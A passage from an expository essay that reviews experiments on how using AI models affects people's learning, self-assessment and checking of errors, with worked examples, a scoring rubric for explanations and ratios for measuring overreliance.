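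We can estimate the size of the sorting if we assume that having the AI made no difference to people who used it for hints or not at all. The 61% who mainly asked for answers must then account for the whole net effect of −4.5 points, which means they lost about 7 points on average (4.5 / 0.61). About a third of their apparent 11-point loss would therefore come from who they were. If hints added 4 points, the loss for those who asked for answers would have to be about 9. Both estimates suggest that copying answers is worse than practising, but both depend on the net effect, which is uncertain.

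The same difficulty affects other studies of how people talk to a model. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports two problem-solving studies in which people who kept thinking for themselves while using AI did better afterwards without it. The paper notes that its design can't show that this way of using AI caused the better performance. People who like thinking may do more of it both with and without AI.

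Researchers can get around this by randomising something that changes how much people ask for help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) randomised the price of help. Its 124 participants used clues to put six objects in order, first without help, then for 20 minutes with or without it, then without it again. The "AI" was a simulation, not a language model. Each request revealed the correct place of one random object and cost either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point, and points were worth money.

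People with cheap help asked for it about twice as often as people with expensive help. All three groups got faster at the puzzles. The group without help improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66 (0.29 less), and the group with cheap help by 1.32 (0.63 less). We would expect this order if taking help gets in the way of learning, and nobody chose their own price. But with about 40 people per group, even the larger difference would arise fairly often by chance, so the result is suggestive at best.

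### Unable or unwilling

Liu and colleagues treat skipping a problem as a failure of persistence. Rachit Dubey, one of the paper's authors, said in Futurism's *AI Use Appears to Have a "Boiling Frog" Effect on Human Cognition* that people were "not willing to try" once the AI was gone.

The way participants were paid makes the skipped problems harder to interpret. They received a fixed fee and knew that it didn't depend on how many problems they solved. Someone who skipped (3/4 − 1/2) × (2/3 + 1/4) may have lost heart, or may have sensibly decided to finish early. The control group was paid the same way, so the fee can't by itself explain why the AI group skipped more in experiment 1. But the skips show only how much effort people make when nothing depends on it, and the same person might work for an hour on a mistake in her own tax return.

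Skips also counted as wrong answers, so the solve rate mixes inability with unwillingness. Looking only at attempted problems roughly separates the two. The AI group got 71% of these right and the control group 82% in experiment 1, compared with 79% and 83% in experiment 2. So the AI group did somewhat worse even when it tried, and skipping accounts for only part of the gap. The separation isn't perfect, because people tend to skip problems they would have got wrong.

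In the puzzle experiment, where correct answers earned money, Wu and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between the groups after the help was removed. People who had previously had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none. They seem to have lost some speed, or failed to gain it, but they kept working until they were about as accurate as everyone else. The task and the kind of help differed from those in the fraction experiment, so this result doesn't refute the finding about skipping. But it is a reason to repeat the fraction experiment with a payment for each correct answer. Researchers could also include some very hard problems and measure how long people work on them before stopping.

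Skipping matters whatever its cause, because a person who could do a task without the model but no longer bothers to is also dependent. She does need a different remedy from someone who can't do it.

### Taking the model away

The AI disappeared without warning in all three experiments. The instructions had told people that ChatGPT "won't be available" for some problems, but not which ones. *Skinner's AI*, a post on the personal blog flyingpenguin, objects that removing the AI abruptly measures the shock of withdrawal, not what people are capable of.

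This objection has some merit. A person who has just lost a helpful tool may be annoyed for a few minutes, and she has only three problems in which to get over it. The control group in the second and third experiments also lost a sidebar, but losing a page of tips is very different from losing a tool that does the work. The control group had also just solved a series of problems unaided, so it was warmed up.

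The objection goes too far in treating the pretest as the true measure of capacity. The control group practised during the learning phase, and people who copied answers missed that practice. Like Colin, they can end up no worse than they started but less capable than if they had practised. Outages also come without warning, so it is useful to know how people cope with them.

The instructions also differed in a way that may matter more. In experiment 2, the control group read that they should use paper and pen and take their time, while the AI group read that they could use the AI however they liked, including for answers. More people in the control group may therefore have had paper in front of them during the final problems, which would give them an advantage unrelated to how GPT-5 affects people's thinking. Giving both groups the same instructions about paper would remove this doubt.

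If any of these explanations is right, the gap should shrink with time, as annoyance fades and everyone starts without a warm-up. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. A second test a week later would show how much of the gap was temporary, though the gap might also close because the control group had forgotten what it practised.

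### A near-replication and an opposite result

The paper by Liu and colleagues has since passed peer review, and they presented it at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026, according to Live Science. Peer reviewers check the reasoning but don't repeat the experiment. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating it, with British adults who practised fractions in August 2026. The researchers registered their predictions and analysis in advance, so they couldn't choose the most flattering analysis afterwards.

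In one experiment, 137 people practised ten problems with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 146 practised without it. Both groups then solved six new problems alone. The group without AI got 65% right and the group with AI got 62%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The analysis excluded nobody for being bad at fractions, so the selection error of experiment 1 can't have occurred here, though there was no pretest of fractions either.

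This isn't strong evidence that the harm is absent. Maier and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.80, meaning that the odds of a correct answer (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) were a fifth lower in the AI group. The 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 1.51, so the AI group's odds might be less than half the other group's, or about 50% higher. They would have needed several hundred people in each group to reliably detect an effect as small as the one in experiment 2.

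The effect might also really have been smaller, because participants knew in advance that they would take a test without AI, and the assistant gave complete solutions only when someone explicitly asked for one. Fewer than 40% of the AI group ever asked. Those who asked more often tended to do worse on the test. But people who were less confident with fractions also asked for more answers, so self-selection is a problem here too, even though the analysis adjusts for confidence.

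Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found an effect in the opposite direction with a design closer to the full procedure. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont took a short test on blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing, which most of them knew little about. They then had up to 35 minutes to learn about the topic and write an essay. The researchers randomly assigned them to a room where they could use GPT-4o and other AI tools, or to one where they could use only ordinary sources such as Google and Wikipedia. Everyone then took a test without help, and another about a week later. Each correct answer earned a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes.

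The students without AI scored 31% before learning and 56% on the first test afterward. Those with access to AI scored about 7 points higher on that test and were still 5 points ahead a week later. Almost 97% of the students came back for the second session, with no sign that one group lost more people, so uneven dropout can't explain the result.

These figures measure the effect of being allowed to use AI, but only about two thirds of the students with access used it. Contractor and Reyes estimate the effect of using it by dividing 6.7 points by the 67% who did, which gives 10 points. Like the calculation for fractions, this assumes that access had no effect on students who didn't use it.

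Students who had been allowed AI while learning were 13 percentage points more likely to cheat on the test that followed. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the extra cheating accounts for at most about a third of the immediate gain.

The most likely reason GPT-4o helped these students, when the newer GPT-5 seems to have hurt people doing fractions, is that the AI replaced different work in each case. People have to do fractions to get better at them, and someone who copies the answer hasn't done any. The students at Middlebury needed to understand new material, and they most often asked the AI for explanations. Those with access spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, which is good preparation for a test of knowledge.

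Results from other trials vary in much the same way. Contractor and Reyes combined their own results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The losses often came from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner, as in Bastani and colleagues' trial in high-school mathematics. Many of the gains came from AI that acted as a coach. The average is a poor guide to the effect of any one person's use, because it combines specially designed tutors with ordinary chat.

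Some studies also find no gain or loss in ability. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people made better decisions while they had AI help but were neither better nor worse at the task afterwards.

### What one person can do alone

A person at home has no control group, but she can record what she is able to do before she uses a model. Suppose she wants to be able to work out what a loan will cost her. Before asking a model anything, she spends ten minutes estimating the total she would repay on an example loan, say £6,000 over three years at 7% interest. She writes down her answer, how she got it, where she got stuck, and the date. Then she uses the model however she likes.

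A week later she works through a comparable loan, perhaps £4,000 over two years at 9%, again in ten minutes and without the model or her notes. She can check both answers with a lender's calculator. The written record matters because people can easily believe afterwards that they knew something all along, or that they knew nothing.

A person's impression of how much they have learned is an unreliable guide. In a study at Middlebury, access to AI raised students' test scores but made almost no difference to how much they thought they knew about their topic. Students who had gone without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25 points, about five times the actual effect. Those who had used it guessed 4 points, which was close to the actual effect.

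If she does better the second time, she has learned something, but she might have learned as much from a printed guide. To find out, she can pick two topics of similar difficulty, such as loans and pensions, and toss a coin to decide which to study with the model and which with a guide. She spends the same amount of time on each, and attempts a problem in each before she starts and another in each a week later. Her improvement with the model minus her improvement with the guide is the model's net effect for her. One pair of topics is too few to rely on, since pensions may be harder than loans, but a large difference would begin to show after five or six pairs.

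## Testing whether the person can explain the idea in their own words

Even in a fair comparison, asking people to explain an idea may not show whether they understand it, because they can repeat an explanation that a language model gave them.

Suppose Colin goes back to the model, asks what was behind the headline and reads the reply twice. A week later a friend asks him about it. "The drug halves the relative risk," he says, "but the absolute risk reduction is only 0.1 percentage points, so the number needed to treat is 1,000." This is correct and would get good marks in many exams. It is probably close to what the model wrote. His friend can't tell whether Colin understands the answer, because he could repeat it without understanding it.

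An answer is good evidence of understanding only if someone who didn't understand would be unlikely to give it. The tester therefore needs questions that the model's reply didn't already answer.

### Four harder questions and a way to score them

One such question is why the number is 1,000. Colin may reply that this is the number needed to treat, which only repeats the term. The number is 1,000 because only one of every 1,000 people who take the drug benefits. Of the others, 998 would have stayed well anyway and one falls ill despite taking it. People easily mistake knowing how to use something for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2026) gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, Colin can use the phrase "number needed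 to treat" without knowing what it means.

The tester can also give him a new case, in which another drug lowers the risk of an equally serious disease from 40 in 100 to 30 in 100 over the same period, and ask which drug does more for the people who take it. The second drug cuts the risk by only a quarter, but it spares one in every 10 people who take it, a hundred times as many as the drug that "halves the risk". Someone who has merely learned that a half is more than a quarter will choose the wrong drug. So might someone who dismisses the 25% because he has learned that percentages in health headlines are always exaggerated.

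A third question is when the figure of 1,000 does not apply. It holds for people with about the same starting risk as those in the trial. If a patient's risk is 20 in 1,000 and the drug halves that too, only 100 people like him need to take it for one to benefit. The figure also leaves out side effects.

Finally, the tester can make a deliberate error and see whether the person corrects it. If a drug cuts a risk from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, she might say that because it halves the risk, it protects 500 of every 1,000 people who take it, when it actually protects one. She should also make some true statements, so that a person can't pass by objecting to everything.

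A simple rubric gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own words | Wrong, or no answer | Correct, but in borrowed terms the person can't explain | Correct, and a friend could follow it |
| Reason | None, or repeats the claim | Partly right | Says what makes the claim true |
| New case | Wrong throughout | Some correct working, wrong conclusion | Correct working and conclusion |
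| Limit | None, or a remark that would fit anything | Names a real limit but not what changes | Names a limit and says what changes |
| Planted error | Accepts it | Doubts it but can't correct it | Corrects it |

Suppose Colin gives his friend's answer to the tester too. When the tester asks for the reason, he repeats the term. He says the second drug is weaker because it cuts the risk by only 25%. When asked about limits, he says everybody is different and you should ask your doctor. He accepts the figure of 500 people because the drug does halve the risk.

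Ruth's first answer is less polished: "Say a thousand people take it. Two of them would have got ill, and now it's one. So nearly everyone's taking it for nothing." She adds that the number is 1,000 because only one person in the thousand has a different outcome. For the new drug she says, "Forty down to thirty, that's ten people in every hundred. Much better than the first one." She thinks the figure would change for someone at higher risk but isn't sure which way. She laughs at the figure of 500 and says it should be one.

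| | Colin | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Own words | 1 | 2 |
| Reason | 0 | 2 |
| New case | 1 | 2 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 |
| Planted error | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 9 |

A marker who saw only their opening answers might well prefer Colin's, which has the technical terms and the exact figure.

This rubric is an illustration, and nobody has checked how well it predicts anything. To rely on it, a tester would need two markers who score separately and don't know who used a model. The tester would also need a comparison group, since Ruth might have scored 9 after reading a leaflet instead. It is better to wait a few days before asking for the explanation, because the model's wording fades from memory.

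The total can also mislead, because some people understand things that they explain badly. A nurse who has compared treatments for twenty years might quickly choose the better drug in the new case and find the planted error, but struggle to say why, especially in a second language. Those two items depend less on being articulate, so they should count for more when results differ between items.

### An experiment with 52 programmers

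The best-known experiment of this kind, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), tested 52 programmers who wrote Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for running several tasks at once. Anthropic, where Tamkin works and where Shen did the research as a fellow, calls the participants "mostly junior", although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

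Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 26 people to do two programming tasks with an assistant based on GPT-4o, and another 26 to do them without AI. The assistant could see participants' code and write the complete solution if asked. Both groups could search the web and had up to 35 minutes for the two tasks. In one, they wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. In the other, they wrote a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

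The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points and covered seven concepts from the library. Some questions asked what would happen in a given situation, such as when one of several running tasks fails. Others asked people to read code or to find a mistake in it, much like the planted error in the rubric. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code because they didn't want to penalise mistakes in syntax, which anyone could look up.

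Anthropic reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 out of 27 points, or about 15%, and Anthropic's chart shows the second group at about 65%. This discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion. The standardised difference is d = 0.738, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time (p = 0.010). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random person from the AI group about 70% of the time. But with only 26 people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. A rough calculation puts it anywhere from about 1 point to about 7.

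The AI group didn't gain much speed in return, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The group took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

The gap between the groups was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned to debug because they had to. The median person in that group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors involved Trio itself. A common mistake was calling a function without telling the program to wait for it, which the quiz also covered. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers broke the scores down by question type only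 after seeing the data, and they didn't vary how many errors people met. If the explanation is right, a test that asked people only to read correct code would miss much of what they had failed to learn.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what participants would remember a month later. Participants received a flat $150 and were told to work as fast as they could, which probably discouraged the AI group from stopping to learn. One member of that group wrote afterwards that they "got lazy" and hadn't read the introduction to Trio closely. A programmer who expected to use the library at work for years would have more reason to read it, although she might also be under deadline pressure.

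In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, GPT-4o only answered questions in a chat window. They expect people to learn even less with tools that write and run code by themselves, but they didn't test such tools, which have since become much more capable.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of people's screens and sorted 24 of the 26 people with AI into six patterns:

| Pattern | People | Quiz score | Minutes | What they did |
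|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | 2 | 86% | 24 | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it |
| Hybrid code and explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 | Asked for code and an explanation together |
| Conceptual inquiry | 7 | 65% | 22 | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves |
| AI delegation | 4 | 39% | 19.5 | Had the AI write everything |
| Progressive reliance | 4 | 35% | 22 | Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest |
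| Iterative AI debugging | 4 | 24% | 31 | Repeatedly had the AI check or fix their code |

The top half of the table is little evidence that people learn more with AI. The group without AI scored 65% to 67%, and the people who asked for explanations or only about concepts did about as well. Only the 86% stands out, and it is the average of two people. Individual scores on this quiz typically varied by about 20 percentage points, so the average for another two people who worked the same way could easily be 15 points lower. The 12 people in the three better patterns together averaged about 69%, which suggests that they learned about as much with AI as they would have without it.

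Even that is uncertain, because people chose how to use the AI. Those who repeatedly asked it to fix their code, for instance, may have worked slowest and scored lowest because they were already confused. Anthropic's summary says the analysis doesn't establish that the patterns of use caused the scores.

Shen and Tamkin also compared people who pasted the AI's code with people who typed it out by hand. The typists took longer but did no better on the quiz. Each group had only nine people, but the result fits Colin's case. A person can put effort into reproducing an answer without working out why it is right.

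### People who use AI when told not to

Shen and Tamkin ran four pilots before the main experiment. In the first, which had 39 participants, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, which had 107 participants and stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers found out partly because the coding platform recorded people copying the instructions and pasting code back in. For the later pilots and the main study, they switched to a recruitment platform that let them record participants' screens.

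Access to a model during the test is a serious problem for anyone who tests explanation remotely. A model can write a good answer to every question in the rubric, including the one about limits, so an unsupervised written test may measure whether someone used a model instead of whether they can explain the idea. If people in both groups use one, the test may miss a real difference between the groups. A person who tests herself at home can also get a misleading result if she looks something up "just to check".

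Talking to people in person or on a call makes this harder, because the tester can ask why, wait for the answer, and then change the numbers. There is another reason to ask one question at a time. In Shen and Tamkin's third pilot, participants scrolled back and forth through the quiz and worked out answers from code in other questions. If Colin sees the new case and the planted error on the same page, one may give away the other.

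### Remembering what one wrote

A more basic test is whether people remember the work they have just done. Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT used this test in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). They asked 54 people, mostly university students, to write short essays in three sessions while a cap of electrodes recorded their brain activity. One group of 18 used ChatGPT (GPT-4o), another used a search engine, and the third had no tools.

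After people wrote their first essay, the researchers asked them to quote a sentence from it. In the ChatGPT group, 15 of the 18 couldn't do so correctly, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. That difference is far too large to be chance, and it suggests that many of the ChatGPT users had paid little attention to their own essays. But quoting a sentence is a poor test of understanding, because people can follow an argument without memorizing its wording, or recite lines they don't understand. In the second session, when people could expect the question, most in all three groups said they could quote something. The first result may therefore reflect what people bothered to remember before they had a reason to.

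The study is best known for its claims about the brain, which have weaker support. Only 18 people came back for a fourth session, in which nine who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and nine who had used no tools wrote with it. Stankovic and colleagues, in a comment on the paper, criticised the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings, and inconsistencies in the reported results. These objections matter less for the count of people who could quote their own writing, because it doesn't depend on the recordings.

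Asking people to write advice comes closer to testing whether they can explain an idea. In an experiment described in Tech.co's *Yet Another Study Shows That AI Use Makes You Less Knowledgeable*, participants researched a topic using either AI or Google, then wrote advice about it to a friend. The AI users wrote less detailed and less helpful advice. The gains at Middlebury College don't necessarily contradict this result, because the students there answered set questions, while the people writing advice decided for themselves how much to say. Thin advice could come from someone who understands little, or from someone who understands enough but sees no point in writing it all down. A tester can find out which by asking the writer a follow-up question.

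### Asking people how well they understand

Most people don't find out how well they understand something until they try to explain it, so asking them to rate their own understanding is much quicker than having them explain the idea, but less reliable.

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people rated their understanding of a thing lower after trying to explain how it works than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow and deep knowledge, and rated how well they understood 48 things such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves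 again.

The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as capital cities), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Someone who asks a model for a recipe may therefore judge quite well whether he could cook the dish again. Colin is more likely to misjudge his understanding, because he needs to know why a large fall in one number can mean a small fall in another. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining one thing can also expose the illusion about unrelated things, so a tester who wants accurate self-ratings could first ask people to explain how a zipper works.

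Looking things up seems to make the illusion worse. In 2015, Matthew Fisher and two colleagues reported nine experiments in which people who had searched the internet for explanations felt more able to explain unrelated matters. They concluded that people confuse what they can find online with what they know. The effect persisted when the comparison group spent the same time on the same content, and appeared even when the search turned up nothing useful. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the basic finding in four experiments, where people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain more highly than people who only read the same explanations.

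These experiments used search engines. A chatbot might have a stronger effect because it gives a fluent answer to the exact question the person asked. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that such answers remove the signs of difficulty that normally prompt people to check their understanding. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence on how AI users judge themselves is more mixed than the news coverage suggests.

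Much of that coverage concerns one paper, *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024). Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, reported its finding that people using ChatGPT scored higher on logic problems but thought they had done much better than they had. The researchers gave people 20 reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. In the first study, 246 people used GPT-4o. On average, they solved 13 problems but thought they had solved 16.5.

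The second study had its own comparison group, and it offered people a small bonus for judging their score accurately:

| | People | Thought they had solved | Had solved | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4o | 245 | 17.1 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 207 | 13.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 |

In the second study, both groups overrated themselves by about four problems. Dolan's article describes the study but leaves this out, so a reader would probably conclude that AI had caused the overconfidence. The comparison in the first study does suggest this, but it used scores other researchers had collected earlier from different people. Both groups in the second study were also about equally bad at telling which of their answers were wrong. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the AI users were more confident about the right one 62% of the time and the others 61%, where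 guessing would give 50%.

Fernandes and colleagues measured how people judged work they had done with GPT-4o, which is weak evidence of what they could do later. But they also asked people in their first study how many problems they would have solved without AI, and the average answer was 11.6. People who worked without AI solved about 9.5 in the earlier research and 9.7 in the second study, so the GPT-4o users seem to have overrated their unaided ability by about two problems. The unaided group in the second study overrated themselves by four, even though they had just done the problems. The groups come from different studies, so this comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that using GPT-4o made people think they could do more alone.

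People can also underrate themselves. In their 2026 experiment with fractions, Maier and colleagues asked participants to predict how many of the six final problems they would get right. Those who had practised with GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.5 problems more than they predicted, and those who had practised without AI scored 0.9 more. The difference between these errors could easily be due to chance. Adults may remember fractions as harder than they are, while a law school problem looks like something any careful reader could solve.

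Self-reports can even be correct about who learned more. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who worked without AI said they had learned more, and they had. One person from the AI group wrote that there were "still a lot of gaps" in their understanding. The Middlebury students, by contrast, hardly noticed their gain. Because the results vary this much, a tester can't correct people's ratings by subtracting a fixed amount for overconfidence and has to test what they can do instead.

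Confidence ratings are still useful if she collects one for each question. Suppose Colin wrongly answers that the drug protects 500 people in every 1,000, and says he is certain. He has no reason to look the figure up, and he may pass it on to someone who is deciding whether to take the drug. If he says he is guessing, he still scores zero on that question but is much more likely to check.

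## Testing whether the person checks sources and notices errors

Colin accepted the false figure of 500 people even though he was taking a test, which gave him reason to be on guard. People get no such warning when they use a model at home or at work, so someone who would catch a false figure in a test may miss it there. A test of checking therefore has to cover the habit of looking for errors as well as the ability to recognise them. Psychologists studied this habit long before language models existed, mostly in aviation.

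### Why people stop watching a machine that works

Automation complacency begins as a reasonable way to divide attention. A person with several jobs to do can attend closely to only one or two at a time. Checking an automated system takes a moment away from the other jobs and almost never reveals a problem, so she checks a little less often, usually without deciding to. This does no harm until the system fails while she is attending to something else.

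In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced this effect in a laboratory. Forty people spent four 30-minute sessions at a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

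After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability caught only about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while people using automation with changing reliability caught about four in five. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well regardless of the automation's reliability.

The group that did badly included people whose automation was constantly poor, so reliable automation can't fully explain their performance. Changes in reliability may have kept the other group alert. A language model's reliability also varies. It may be excellent on common medicines and poor on rare ones, but its prose is equally fluent in both cases, so this variation probably does much less to keep the user alert.

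### Missed events and wrong instructions

People also miss things without automation, so a fair test needs a group that works without it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment that included such a group. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

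Across 100 events, the aid failed to report 6 and gave wrong instructions for another 6. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the 6 unreported events (*errors of omission*), compared with 0.2 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.9 of the 6 wrong instructions (*errors of commission*), although the correct information was on the same screen. Almost a quarter followed all six.

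Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said that the gap should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall. The middle row of this table comes from subtracting the students' scores on the ordinary events from their total scores:

| | Events | Right with the aid | Right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
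| Aid silent or wrong | 12 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid raised the students' correct responses by about 0.13 per event when it was right and lowered them by about 0.52 per event when it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about one event in five. This figure is rough because people would probably watch a worse aid more closely, and because Skitka counted any button press, even a wrong one, as noticing a silent event. The calculation also treats all events as equally important, although missing an engine fire is much worse than answering a radio call late.

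Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. The same could happen to someone who asks a model to check a contract and then feels that the checking is done.

### Experts, teams and training

According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency occurs in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't remove it. Automation bias also affects both groups, and teams as well as individuals. The review attributes both problems largely to attention. A complacent person doesn't look at the raw information, while someone with automation bias may look at it but give it too little weight.

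The review also concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, but in Skitka's second experiment, training did reduce it. The 144 students worked either alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group learned that they must verify, and also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Out of 6 wrong instructions, the groups followed an average of 3.8, 3.3 and 2.6 respectively, and only the third group did clearly better than the others.

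Teaching students about the errors cut the number of wrong instructions they followed by about a third, though they still followed more than two in six. It did not reduce errors of omission. Having a partner didn't reduce either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen. The warning under many chat windows that the model can make mistakes is quite similar to that prompt, so there is little reason to expect it to help much.

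Training may also fail because it treats the wrong cause. Alberdi (2009), writing about alerting systems in health care and elsewhere, objects that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people make these errors. Suppose software marks suspicious spots on X-rays, and a doctor overlooks a tumour on an unmarked one. She may have been careless, or she may have examined it carefully but given slightly too much weight to the absence of marks, which does make a tumour less likely if the software is good. Telling her to be more vigilant would do little about the second problem.

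### Two ratios for measuring overreliance

A tester needs to separate people who recognise the model's errors from people who just distrust it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, do this by having each person answer twice, before and after seeing the AI's advice. Without the first answer, the tester can't tell whether a person who agrees with the AI changed their mind because of its advice or already thought the same.

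They then calculate two ratios:

relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the AI's correct answer ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept their correct answer ÷ times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

These can be called a switching ratio and a holding-firm ratio. Both run from 0 to 1, and someone who judged advice perfectly would score 1 on both.

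Suppose a woman judges 100 claims about health as true or false, sees a model's verdict on each, and answers again:

| First answers | Claims | Her final answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 |
| Only the model right | 30 | 27 |
| Only the woman right | 10 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

She was right on 60 claims before she saw the model's verdicts and on 80 afterwards, which is no better than the model alone. She switched to the correct answer on 27 of the 30 claims where the model was right and she was wrong, a switching ratio of 0.90. On the ten claims where she was right and the model was wrong, she kept her answer on three and gave it up on seven, a holding-firm ratio of 0.30.

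Someone who copied every verdict would also score 80%, with ratios of 1.00 and 0. A more careful person who switched on 22 of the 30 claims and held firm on 8 of the 10 would score 80% too, with ratios of 0.73 and 0.80. All three people have the same final accuracy, but only the careful one would be much help on a day when the model was unusually bad. Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues also note that different ways of relying on AI affect the quality of decisions differently, and that people often can't tell whether a recommendation is correct.

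It helps to compare how often a person switches to the model's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. The woman in the table switches 90% of the time when it is right and 70% when it is wrong, so she can tell the difference slightly. The careful person's rates are 73% and 20%. A person who never switched would have a perfect holding-firm ratio without showing any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

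This comparison changes how to interpret the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was an older kind of text classifier, not a language model. The researchers gave each person 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong on half. Some people saw only the AI's classification, while others also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it most.

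| | Switching ratio | Holding-firm ratio | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 30% | 72% | 28% |
| With highlighted words | 39% | 69% | 31% |

People who saw only the AI's verdict switched about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so they could hardly tell wrong advice from right. Schemmer and colleagues took the holding-firm ratio of 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people held firm mostly because they rarely changed their answers at all. Highlighting widened the gap between the two switching rates from about 1 percentage point to 8, though with 100 people per group this gain may be due to chance.

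A style of explanation can also do well on one ratio and badly on the other, so measuring only one can make it look better than it is. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people whose explanations included examples were more likely to switch to correct advice than people whose explanations only showed which features had influenced the AI. But they were less likely to stick with their own answer when the advice was wrong than people who got no explanation.

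The ratios leave out cases where the person and the model agree. This is reasonable for measuring who persuaded whom, but the last row of the woman's table is arguably the most dangerous, because nothing prompts her to look again when the model repeats her mistake. If someone in that position still reaches the right answer, one scheme calls it appropriate reliance and another calls it "beneficial under-reliance", according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures. The review also finds only limited research on whether these measures are valid across fields.

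Another problem is that people often ask a model about things they know nothing about, as Colin did. If he has no first answer to stick with, he can find an error only by checking something other than the model. Knowledge seems to help people judge advice. *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues, 2023) links what people learn during a task to how appropriately they rely on AI, in an experiment with 100 participants.

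### What a check costs and what it is worth

Checking takes time, and most of the time it only confirms what the model said. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh this effort against the benefit of being right, usually without noticing that they do. A simple version of the idea is that a check is worth making if

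cost of checking < chance the answer is wrong × chance the check would reveal it × harm from acting on it

Suppose that a model gives wrong train times once in 20 answers, that the railway's website would almost certainly show the mistake, and that missing the train would cost £40. A check is then worth about £2, which easily justifies a minute on the website. If the model is wrong only once in 1,000 answers, the check is worth about 4p, and most people would reasonably skip it.

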